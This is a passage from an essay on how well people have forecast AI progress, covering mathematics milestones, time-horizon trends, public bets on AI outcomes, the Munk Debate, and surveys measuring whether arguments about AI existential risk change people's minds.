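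The high forecasters also relied on a January 2025 prediction by the head of Google DeepMind, which the low forecasters either did not mention or dismissed as corporate talk. He had said that his company, working with mathematicians, would solve one of the problems in the next 12 to 18 months. It later emerged that he meant Navier–Stokes. Another company announced the solution, only about two months later than he had predicted. A quarter of the experts gave AI at least an even chance of success by 2030, and another quarter gave it 10% or less. By Bayes' rule, the proofs favour the first group's view over the second's by at least five to one.

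Some disagreement remains about what would count. Some forecasters who gave low probabilities noted that the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, so the 2027 deadline could pass without an award if the scoring depended on one. One also pointed out that AI had to contribute something people probably could not have produced without it. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), mathematicians are still working through a rival 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who used no AI. Masullo had shared his work with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement but had not finished writing it up. If his proof holds, it would show that people could prove the Riemann hypothesis without AI.

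Even people who had seen the Navier–Stokes solution did not expect another Millennium problem to be solved so soon. Williams reports that superforecasters on the panel gave a 10% chance that another would be solved by the end of 2026. Williams also reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. The superforecasters had still moved well above the historical rate, which would give about 1% for a three-month period.

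Opinions differ on what the proof implies about the danger from AI. Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams thinks he may be right, but also that the models' ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, and that the same models might struggle to plan a wedding. Anyone who held this second view before November has little reason to abandon it now, since a proof in mathematics would be expected under either view.

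Forecasts of AI's time horizon went out of date even faster. When the April 2026 survey opened, the best model could complete software tasks of about 1.5 hours with an 80% success rate. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The expert and superforecaster medians matched the old trend of doubling every seven months, which would turn 1.5 hours into about 3.4 over the remaining 8.4 months. On 8 May METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That already exceeded the public's forecast, and it meant that more than four-fifths of the increase experts expected by December had arrived in under three weeks. Published time horizons jump when new models appear, so one result can exaggerate a trend. But Anthropic has released stronger models since, and the year's final figure will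 probably exceed all three medians.

For a longer task, the experts predicted slower progress than the trend implies. They gave an even chance that AI would reach eight hours at 80% success by 2030, while superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. Starting from METR's May figure, seven-month doublings would reach eight hours in early 2027. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030 would require the doubling time to lengthen to between two and a half and three years. The two medians may reflect different panellists, but anyone who holds both views needs to explain why progress would slow so much as soon as 2026 ended.

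The panel had made a similar mistake about programming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey from late 2025, in which the median expert expected the best model to score 14% on a set of very hard coding problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A reader pointed out that the set contained 15 problems, so 33% meant five. The top four earlier models had solved one each, but together they had solved three different problems, which makes the step to five look smaller, though the median expert had still expected it to take five years.

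### A bet on the forecasters themselves

In October 2025 Nate Silver said AI would take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen said one or two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*. At the time, a linear extrapolation of results on the institute's own benchmark gave a date of late 2026.

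Cowen was much closer. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in July the institute announced that AI had probably drawn level with skilled human forecasters on that benchmark. De Neufville had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people, but he changed his mind. He had suspected that the models were bad at producing new insights, and their solutions to open mathematical problems removed that doubt. His case shows that sceptics can revise their views quickly when they have identified a specific obstacle and it disappears.

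Professional human forecasters may still have a slight lead over AI systems. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professionals with a team of the ten best AI systems on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The humans' average lead fell from 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 that summer. The last two leads were too small to distinguish from chance. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, notes that people who extrapolate trends had long predicted that AI would pass the best humans in 2026 or 2027.

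### Where expectations were too high

Some predictions have overestimated AI progress. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent public predictions, of which five had been resolved by September. Only the prediction of an olympiad gold medal had come true on time. Among the four that missed, Elon Musk had predicted an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had predicted that AI would write 90% of code that year, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that AI agents would join the workforce. The other was an older prediction by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that AI would make radiologists obsolete. The site's unnamed editors chose the predictions for the attention they attracted, so the one-in-five success rate does not measure the accuracy of AI forecasts in general.

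It also conflicts less with Todd's verdict than it seems to, because the site marks a prediction as missed once its deadline passes, while Todd looks at how late the predicted event came. He found that what company leaders promised within six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months. On that evidence, a listener should push the leaders' dates back rather than ignore them. But for a government that must decide this month, a year's delay can determine whether it faces an emergency or an ordinary policy question.

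The clearest case of excessive expectations comes from a randomised trial. METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* studied 16 programmers who had worked on their own software projects for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or barred AI for each of 246 tasks. The programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, while economists predicted 39% and machine-learning experts 38%. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

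The programmers still believed afterwards that AI had made them 20% faster, when it had slowed them down. People often cite their own daily work as evidence that AI is useful, and this result shows that such impressions can be wrong. The programmers knew their code extremely well, which left less for AI to add, and they spent time writing instructions and correcting the output. The result does not apply to beginners, unfamiliar code or models released later.

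In August 2025, METR began repeating the experiment with newer tools, and it reported the results in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less, though both confidence intervals included zero effect. The design had also become unreliable, because between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. AI probably helped most with those missing tasks, so METR thought the true speed-up was larger. But it considered the size too uncertain to rely on and began changing the design.

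In early 2025, the burden of proof was on people who said that AI made experienced programmers faster, and they could not meet it. A sceptic who quotes the 19% slowdown from METR's first trial has a harder task in late 2026, because METR's follow-up points to a speedup. The first trial is still good evidence that confident users and experts can both be wrong about a practical effect that nobody has measured.

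### From test scores to paid work

One explanation for the opposite errors is that forecasters underestimated what AI could do in tests and overestimated how much that would help at work. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects, so it is closer to work than most benchmarks. The best agent's score on it rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026. In Anthropic's results, two other recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%, so the choice of model still makes a large difference.

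A client can turn such a score into a decision. Suppose they try an agent first, check the result and hire a professional at the full fee if the work is not good enough. If the agent and the checking together cost a share c of the professional's fee, and the agent succeeds with probability s, the expected cost is:

cost as a share of the fee = c + (1 − s)

Trying the agent saves money when this is less than 1, that is, when c is less than s. With the 2025 score, the agent and the checking could cost no more than 2.5% of the fee. For a $200 project that is $5, which would pay for almost no checking. With the 2026 score the limit is about $83. Test scores can therefore rise for years with almost no economic effect and then make many uses worthwhile in a short time. The calculation leaves out delay and the harm from errors that the client doesn't notice, both of which lower the limit.

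The index shifts part of the burden of proof. In late 2025, the best agent succeeded on only one project in 40, and anyone who predicted that agents would soon do a good deal of freelance work had to explain that result. The success rate has since risen to about two in five, so critics who say that benchmark gains don't carry over to paid projects now have to explain the increase. But the projects come with written instructions and a finished product for comparison, whereas many jobs also require people to find out what is needed, persuade colleagues and take responsibility when something goes wrong. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan can therefore accept the new score and still expect organisations to change slowly.

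LEAP's experts also separate AI's capability from its effects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports their forecasts for the rapid scenario, in which AI matches or surpasses the best people by 2030. In that scenario, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades, and gave only a 10% chance of growth of at least 10%. Because these forecasts already assumed very capable AI, the experts would presumably need more than a higher benchmark score to believe in explosive growth.

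They may be too cautious again, as the panel was too cautious about mathematics and programming. But the 2022 forecasters were too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture, which depend on factories, permits and customers as well as clever ideas. AI's effect on the economy depends on these things too. Better evidence would come from how clients spend their money, such as the share of freelance projects they give to an AI agent first and how often they then pay a person to redo the work.

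## Public debates, joint statements and bets

In 2008, long before anyone was scoring forecasts about AI, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated its course on a blog they then shared. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that thousands of readers followed the exchange.

Hanson expected a gradual AI revolution, like the agricultural and industrial ones, in which inventions such as gears, steam engines and railways build on one another over decades or centuries. His account of growth eras allows for a sharp acceleration, but across the whole economy. Yudkowsky thought a single project could leave everyone else behind within weeks, because an AI that is good at designing AI could use each improvement to find the next.

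Hanson and Yudkowsky each thought the other bore the burden of proof. Hanson trusted general patterns that economists had tested on many past inventions more than an untested theory about minds, so he wanted Yudkowsky to show why AI would be an exception. Yudkowsky answered that human brains of the same basic design had produced all those inventions. The patterns might fail once the inventor itself was improving, so he wanted Hanson to show that they would still hold.

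The debate settled little between them. In 2014 Hanson wrote "I Still Don't Get Foom", using Yudkowsky's word for a sudden takeoff. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go and within days surpassed the version that had beaten a world champion. Yudkowsky counted this as evidence for his side, while Hanson replied that mastering one kind of game was little evidence about a system that could do everything. Language models have since provided some evidence for each view. Using one general method, they have learned a huge range of skills, which fits Yudkowsky's view better. But this took enormous investment, and several companies have kept pace with one another, which fits Hanson's.

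### Looking for something to bet on

In late 2021 Yudkowsky had a similar argument with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI. Both were worried about superintelligence, but they disagreed mainly about the years before it arrives. Christiano expected AI to transform the economy first, in steps that people could see coming. He had written in an essay that a "slow takeoff" therefore means AI has a larger impact sooner. In his comments on the essay, Yudkowsky (2021) called this phrasing disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect the large effects to be further from the present.

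Christiano assumed by default that new inventions rarely make much difference by themselves, because in a crowded field somebody has usually already built something nearly as good. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, questioned this in the transcript that Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky published. He argued that a much better algorithm either is within reach or isn't, and he did not see why the usual size of innovations should indicate which. The record is still some evidence, because if such algorithms were common, researchers in other fields should have found more of them, and large jumps would be less rare.

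Yudkowsky and Christiano also tried to use a new result as evidence. EfficientZero, an AI system that learned Atari games from very little play, looked to Yudkowsky like the sort of leap that Christiano's view made unlikely. But one estimate in the transcript was that the closest earlier system would need only about four times as much practice to match it. An older version of that system had used 20 billion frames of play instead of 200 million, so how large the leap looked depended heavily on which earlier system they compared it with. Christiano thought the biggest misunderstanding might be about what his view was.

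Yudkowsky and Christiano then looked for something to bet on. Yudkowsky listed three things he thought more likely if Christiano was right: the world economy doubling within four years at some point before the world ends, somebody spending $10 trillion on training one AI model, and fairly ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year. Christiano offered to bet on the growth, but he did not expect the programmers' salaries at all, and he did not expect the $10 trillion model until after people had faced the main danger. They also looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely and Christiano did not, so that Yudkowsky could make surprising predictions too. Christiano reports in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that they found no clean disagreement that would be resolved "before the end of days".

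Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble agreeing on a bet partly because they disagreed about what can be predicted. Yudkowsky thought it was easier to know where AI would end up than how it would get there. He offered to bet against a long list of Christiano's predictions, because he thought someone who expects smooth progress should be able to make many of them. Christiano wanted Yudkowsky to name a sudden jump and propose odds. Each was asking the other to make the risky predictions. Yudkowsky's position is coherent, since an engineer can be sure that a bridge will fall without knowing the day. But if a theory makes no unusual predictions about the next few years, what happens in those years can't give it much support.

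### What the olympiad bet tested

Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one event to disagree about. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that it would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky gave gold at least 16%. Christiano's figure for gold was close to what the experts in the 2022 tournament later gave. The two staked what they called epistemic credit rather than money.

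When people do bet money, the odds show roughly what they believe. Suppose one person stakes A that something will happen and another stakes B that it won't. The first person expects to gain if their probability p satisfies:

p > A/(A + B)

A commenter worked out stakes for this case in play money, with Yudkowsky putting up 37 and Christiano 333. Both would break even if the probability of a gold medal were 37/370, or 10%. Yudkowsky's probability was 16%, so he expects to gain about 22, and Christiano's was 8%, so he expects to gain about 7. Both should accept, because 10% falls between their probabilities. Yudkowsky would have refused even odds, since he also thought the gold medal unlikely.

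Odds can serve some of the purposes for which people invoke a burden of proof. Someone who calls a prediction extraordinary should be willing to offer long odds against it. If they won't offer better than three to one, they have shown that they don't find it very extraordinary. The possibility of losing also makes people more careful about wording. The terms of the olympiad bet eventually covered whether an AI could write its proofs in ordinary language, how much computing it could use, and what to do if a company made a hundred attempts and reported the best.

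A single bet is a weak test when both people expect the same result. Yudkowsky gave an AI winning gold a probability of 16%, and Christiano gave it 8%. A win would therefore favour Yudkowsky by a likelihood ratio of 2, while no win would favour Christiano by 92 to 84, or about 1.1. Christiano said that neither of them had thought carefully about the question, and that it would be reasonable for observers not to update much either way.

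He also wrote down in advance how a gold medal would change his views. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 might rise from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a hard (sudden) takeoff from 30% to 50%. Because he gave the medal only an 8% chance, he had to become slightly less worried if it was not won, to be consistent. His 25% would have had to fall to about 23.7%, since 0.08 × 40% + 0.92 × 23.7% = 25%.

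In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold, and Christiano conceded. But neither system solved the sixth and hardest problem. In *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought this made the outcome less clear-cut, because Christiano had largely doubted that AI would solve the hardest problem. Christiano's forecast on that problem was right, but he had given a gold-level result an 8% chance.

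Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals revealed little about progress. The five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything an AI had managed, so that year's exam could barely distinguish a modest improvement from a large one. Mowshowitz was more impressed by the method OpenAI reported, which used a general language model and no outside tools. The bet covered only the medal, so predicting the method earned no credit.

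Christiano had changed his view before the result came in. In a comment on the betting market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he wrote that AI's progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. In 2021 he had at first thought a medal by 2025 was out of the question, then raised his estimate within a week after looking at old problems and medal thresholds. He thought he had erred at first because people tend to overestimate the difficulty of tasks in their own field (he had competed at the olympiad himself), and that a wish to seem consistent had then kept his final estimate too low.

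This makes it hard to say how much the medal itself changed his mind. Someone who has watched four years of fast progress has already done most of their updating before the last result arrives. A copy of the market from shortly before the contest shows a 45% chance of gold. The market jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement. For people who had raised their estimates along the way, the result was much weaker evidence than Christiano had planned for in 2022.

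### The Munk Debate

Public debates provide a different kind of evidence because the organisers can count the audience's votes. At a sold-out event in Toronto on 22 June 2023, four scientists debated the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat" (Munk Debates, *Munk Dialogue on AI*). Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, spoke for the motion. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute spoke against it.

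Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion and 92% said they might change their minds. Afterwards, 64% agreed, and the sceptics won under the organisers' rules because they had gained votes. Karl von Wendt, who sides with Bengio and Tegmark, warns in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023) that the voting system broke down at the end. The organisers had to collect the second vote by email, and nobody outside the organisation knows how many people answered.

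A change of three points could easily come from who replied. Suppose an audience of 1,000 has 670 supporters and 330 opponents, and nobody changes their mind. If 60% of the supporters and 68.5% of the opponents answer the email, the count will be 402 to 226, or 64% in favour.

Even a perfect count would have favoured the sceptics slightly. If a fraction x of each side switches, the majority loses more people than it gains. Starting from 67% and 33%, the majority's share falls by:

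x × (67 − 33) = 34x percentage points

If about 9% of each side had switched, the vote would have moved by three points even though both sides were equally persuasive. A fairer measure would be the share of each side that switched, which requires tracking each person's vote.

The speakers disagreed about what each side had to prove. Tegmark argued that since nobody could be sure superintelligence would be safe or impossible, people should be humble and take the risk seriously. He repeatedly asked his opponents how likely they thought the risk was. LeCun compared it to the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity, and Tegmark put the asteroid risk at 1 in 100 million. Mitchell would not give a number. One reader of von Wendt's account complained that Tegmark had reversed the burden of proof. Mitchell called the warnings ungrounded speculation, which assumes that the people giving them have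 to prove their case first.

The motion made this worse because it set neither a probability nor a date. A threat with a 1% chance of occurring in the next two centuries might fit Tegmark's reading of "poses an existential threat" but not Mitchell's. Part of LeCun's answer was that people would not be foolish enough to deploy a dangerous system. Someone could accept that prediction about human effort and still vote for the motion, just as a person can call fire a threat to a city with an excellent fire brigade.

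Both sides also used history to shape the audience's initial assumptions. Mitchell and LeCun recalled that people had often panicked about new technology. Tegmark described weapons growing more destructive, from sticks to guns to bombs that could kill millions. Both comparisons are true, but they help little in estimating the risk from AI, because the panics involved no technology that could act by itself and people controlled all the weapons. In a debate, such comparisons mainly make one side's conclusion seem normal before that side has argued for it.

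Bengio was the only speaker who described changing his mind. He had thought superhuman AI was a long way off until he saw ChatGPT and GPT-4. He later corrected von Wendt, who had reported Bengio's range of 10% to 50% as the probability of catastrophe. The range was for the probability of superhuman AI, and it came from a show of hands among researchers, most of whom knew little about AI safety. Quoting von Wendt's version would have attributed to those researchers a view about extinction, which they had not been asked about.

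### What opponents leave unsaid

Koçak and colleagues compared the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, including LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, who never debated each other on the show. They paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones from other guests. On existential risk, 82% of the pairs contradicted each other, compared with 37% on employment. The figure was 26% on human relationships, because optimists and pessimists were often talking about different things.

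Claims about causes were the largest source of the disagreements about existential risk. In the claims that Koçak and colleagues collected, the two sides differed over whether people design AI or whether its behaviour emerges in ways they cannot foresee. The most common pessimistic account, given by 12 speakers, was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that left no room for humans. Ten optimists saw no credible route to superintelligence in the near future, and others argued that AI lacks the drives that evolution gave animals.

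This difference could explain why each side feels entitled to its default. People expect a designed object to do roughly what its makers intended, so they ask for evidence before believing it will do something else. They don't expect that of something whose abilities surprise its makers. The speakers rarely spell this out. About three-quarters of the conclusions about AI in the interviews depended on at least one premise the speaker hadn't stated, and speakers left definitions and values unstated most often.

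The results depend on language models filling in those missing premises sensibly. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 reconstructed arguments, but they did not check the later step of deciding which premises clashed. A real conversation would also go differently, since people concede points and explain what they meant. Koçak and colleagues offer the method mainly to bystanders who want to know what a dispute depends on, and they don't expect it to reconcile the two sides.

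### The joint article of 2025

The *AI 2027* team met Narayanan and Kapoor, the two Princeton scientists behind *AI as Normal Technology*, after the two sides had criticised each other in print. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, published by the AI Futures Project, members of the *AI 2027* team rejected six of the essay's claims, including that advanced AI would be slow to spread, that progress has strict speed limits, and that people shouldn't prepare for risks that are not yet immediate. Narayanan and Kapoor explained why they thought a middle ground was hard to find in a guide on their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*.

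In July 2025 some of them attended a two-day workshop at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where they tried to find strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised when they couldn't. Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher, then drafted a joint statement, which the group published in Asterisk that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

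Much of the agreement depends on the article's definition of "strong AGI" as systems that learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and that can do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. Both camps expect AI to behave broadly like a normal technology until such systems exist, but accept that the results would not be normal at all if companies built and deployed them within a decade.

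| Subject | What both camps accept | What they still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores | AI may beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | How far the scores predict success at real work |
| Everyday tasks | In 2029 AI may still fail to book a flight reliably | Whether such flaws last for about ten years or much longer |
| Strong AGI | It will probably not arrive before 2029 | Whether developers can build it without long experience in the real world |
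| Safety | Alignment is unsolved, and people should treat every system as possibly misaligned | Whether other controls would hold against superhuman AI |
| AI that automates AI research | Doing this in secret would be dangerous | Whether it would lead to an intelligence explosion |

The fourth row assigns a burden of proof, although the article doesn't use the phrase. If people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, then anyone who wants to trust one with something important has to give a reason. The article also says developers should publish detailed reports on how and why they believe their systems are safe, and independent auditors should check them. Two camps with very different forecasts could agree on this because it doesn't depend on them. The reporting requirement is a burden of production in the legal sense, and the article doesn't say how convincing the reports must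 be before a company may proceed.

Nobody in the joint article says that an opponent's argument changed their mind. The *AI 2027* team had changed its forecasts, but it credits events and a better model. Its three median dates for strong AGI were 2028, 2031 and 2031 when it published the scenario in April 2025, and 2030, 2035 and 2033 by the time of the joint article. In the meetings, each camp learned that it had misjudged how much the other already accepted.

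If both camps expect benchmark scores to soar and everyday mistakes to continue in the near future, neither observation favours either camp. The evidence that would distinguish their views comes late. Narayanan and Kapoor say that if strong AGI arrived within the decade, their view would have failed or stopped being useful. In a passage the article quotes, they also admit they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves "recursive self-improvement", meaning that it automates the research that improves it. *AI 2027* treats some tests of AI research ability as important evidence of how close that is.

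Narayanan may have named an earlier test. According to a comment on the EA Forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, he said in an interview that he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. By late 2026, the best agents were completing about two in five of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. He did not specify the tasks or the success rate, so whether this meets his test is open to interpretation. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic is similarly open to interpretation on the question of self-improvement, because AI was clearly speeding up research there but had not taken it over.

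Both camps expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but that already looks doubtful. In 2026 AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as Lance Fortnow recounts, and solved famous problems in mathematics. Mathematics may be a special case, because a computer can check the answers, while laboratory science also needs experiments. Even so, these results slightly weaken the case for trusting a forecast because opponents agree on it.

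The joint article promised further work on measurements that could distinguish the two futures. In a November 2026 essay with Rishi Bommasani, Kapoor and Narayanan kept their main earlier point, that people and institutions will set the pace, while taking the automation of AI research seriously. This is close to what they had conceded in the joint article, so it is more a change of emphasis than a change of mind.

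### Putting money on it

Bets require people to name the test in advance, which the joint article did not quite do. In *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, posted in May 2023, the LessWrong user azsantosk (2023) described a bet with Michael Vassar, a former president of the institute that Yudkowsky helped found. The terms followed a Metaculus question but dropped its requirement that the AI be open-source, and Mowshowitz agreed to decide any dispute. Google's and OpenAI's medals came before the deadline. Vassar had asked by email, when he and azsantosk made the bet, how winning such bets could get people to update their beliefs.

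A bet helped to change the mind of one AI sceptic, the economist Bryan Caplan. In January 2023, after ChatGPT got a D on one of his exams, he bet Matthew Barnett that no AI would get A's on at least five of six of his exams by January 2029. Two months later GPT-4 got an A on the same exam. Caplan wrote that enthusiasts had cried wolf about AI for decades and that GPT-4 was the wolf. Although the bet did not produce this evidence, Caplan could not easily say afterwards that the test was the wrong one, because he had chosen it himself and knew what his students found hard.

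A larger bet, between the AI critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, runs until the end of 2027. They listed ten tasks, such as following the plot of a new film and writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. If AI can do at least eight, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. By the formula above, Brundage comes out ahead on average only if the chance of success is more than 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. Marcus could reasonably accept the bet even if he thought AI would probably succeed. The odds put nearly all the burden of proof on Brundage, so if he loses, it will show that he was overconfident, but not that AI made little progress.

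People can bet on whether others will change their minds. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 446*, Scott Alexander reports winning $250,000 on the prediction that two years of new evidence would not persuade superforecasters that Covid came from a laboratory. He says he was betting on the question itself, but at least as much on decisive evidence rarely turning up years after an event and people rarely changing their minds without it. A similar bet could be made on whether superforecasters will become more worried about AI by 2030, which was the most informative crux for the sceptics in the 2023 study.

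Human extinction is much harder to bet on, because a person who predicts it correctly can't collect. Christiano faced this problem when he tried to write terms for the bet on economic growth. He expected the world economy to double over a four-year period before the world ended, and Yudkowsky did not, so Yudkowsky would win only if the world ended first. Christiano suggested paying Yudkowsky when the end looked close, for example if growth reached 50% in one year after being below 10% the year before. But he found it unsatisfying to settle a bet just before a catastrophe on rather arbitrary signs.

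A pessimist who bets that the world will end can't collect after winning, so the obvious fix is to pay the pessimist first. In 2017 Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky promised to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030. If Yudkowsky values a dollar equally at either date, he gains on average when the chance of such an ending is above 50%. Caplan, who thinks the world will survive, is in effect making a 13-year loan at about 5.5% interest above inflation.

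But a loan also reflects how much each person wants cash now and how far the lender trusts the borrower. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the world will end within ten years. They see a 90% chance of having to repay, so they can accept a total repayment about 11% larger than they otherwise would, which raises the yearly interest rate by only about one percentage point. Interest rates ordinarily differ between borrowers by more than that. A worried person with a good credit rating would do better to borrow from a bank, which would reveal nothing about their beliefs, and a poor person might take the bet without being worried.

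Long bets also tie up money, as traders complained when the olympiad market opened with more than three years to run. Bets on events that resolve sooner avoid most of these problems, provided the two sides predict different outcomes. Yudkowsky and Christiano found one such event after many hours of discussion, and participants in the 2025 workshop found none.

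## Experiments on whether arguments change minds about AI risk

The organisers of the Munk Debate could compare only the totals of two votes. Researchers learn more by matching each person's answers before and after an event, as Kestin and Soares (2026) did at Harvard in March 2026 for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was also the speaker. He spent about 13 minutes presenting the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

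About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed the survey before and after. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The average, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 kept it the same.

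| How much attendees said they already knew | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

A simple explanation for why the experts' estimates did not rise is that they had already heard the arguments and allowed for them. The groups had started with similar estimates, so the experts had about as much room to raise theirs. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were also better able to weigh the counterarguments, such as the idea that language models may grasp human values because they learn from human writing. That might explain a fall, but only two experts lowered their estimates. If each had been equally likely to go up or down, both would have gone down by chance a quarter of the time.

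Respondents reported their prior knowledge only after the event. Those surprised by the talk may have concluded they had known very little, which would produce some of the pattern in the table.

### What the Harvard result leaves open

The event had no control group, so nobody knows how far the answers would have moved if the same people had heard a talk about something else. People who have just listened to a speaker for an hour can also guess which answer he hopes for, and that can influence the answer they give. Psychologists call this a demand effect, and anonymous polling only reduces it. No later survey checked whether the change lasted.

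The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title. Their median estimate beforehand was about 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The Harvard version told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", which is itself a default. An attendee who expects governments to step in could answer 70% under that assumption and still put the overall risk at 20%.

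Everyone knew in advance which side Soares would take. A listener who allows for that should become more worried if the case is better than expected and less worried if it is worse, so one would expect a fair number of people to move each way. Since nearly five times as many people became more worried as less worried, either Soares was more convincing than most of them had expected or they didn't allow enough for hearing mainly one side.

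Kestin and Soares calculate that the balance of rises and falls was 3,734 times more probable under the best-fitting hypothesis than if rises and falls were equally likely. This is strong evidence that the audience's views shifted, but it isn't evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

### Machine learning researchers

In early 2022 Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all selected from submissions to two leading conferences, and asked what they thought of the main arguments for worrying about advanced AI. Thirty said at some point that AGI would never happen, but nine of those also gave a rough date for it during the interview. Gates asked 58 of the researchers directly whether they had changed their minds about anything, and 24 said they had. The share among all 97 was probably lower, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or unlikely to have changed their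 minds.

Gates wrote to the researchers again five or six months later, and 82 of the 86 contacted replied. About half said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. This is the most encouraging result for anyone who hopes to persuade experts, but the question about beliefs was yes-or-no, so a researcher could answer yes after becoming slightly more worried or after deciding that the arguments were worse than they had thought. Gates did not collect numerical estimates before and after the interviews, and had no comparison group of researchers who talked about something else.

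Field's randomised test of four short readings, described earlier, included such a comparison and found no effect beyond what chance could explain. About 22 people per reading answered again, so the test could have detected only a large effect. Some respondents rejected the style of reasoning altogether. One complained that the reading extrapolated naively from a graph, and that anyone who could predict the future that way would be rich from the stock market. Better writing would probably not have persuaded this person.

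Gates and a colleague also asked 28 researchers to rate introductory readings on AI safety. The researchers most liked a series of posts by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt that barely discusses existential risk. They were much less fond of two essays, by Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith, that argue directly that the danger is real. Such ratings are a poor guide to persuasion, because people agree most easily with a text that contains little they don't already believe.

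### The public

Katja Grace and Nathan Young tested ten arguments for AI risk on about 570 Americans. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would lead to extinction or a substantial loss of human power, read one argument, and estimated again. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. Estimates rose by an average of about 1.3 percentage points, according to AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*.

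Some participants instead read a dummy argument, which had the same introduction as the others but said only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. It raised estimates less than most of the real arguments did, though two real arguments did worse. Much of the movement in the poll may therefore have come from answering the same question twice. Participants rated the dummy the third most compelling of the eleven arguments. One participant rated a real argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

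The argument from expert opinion did worst, although campaigners often use it. Participants read that experts gave human extinction a substantial probability, "e.g. 5%". As a commenter suggested, this probably reassured many of them, because the median participant had started at 11%. The same sentence might have alarmed an audience that started at 0.1%.

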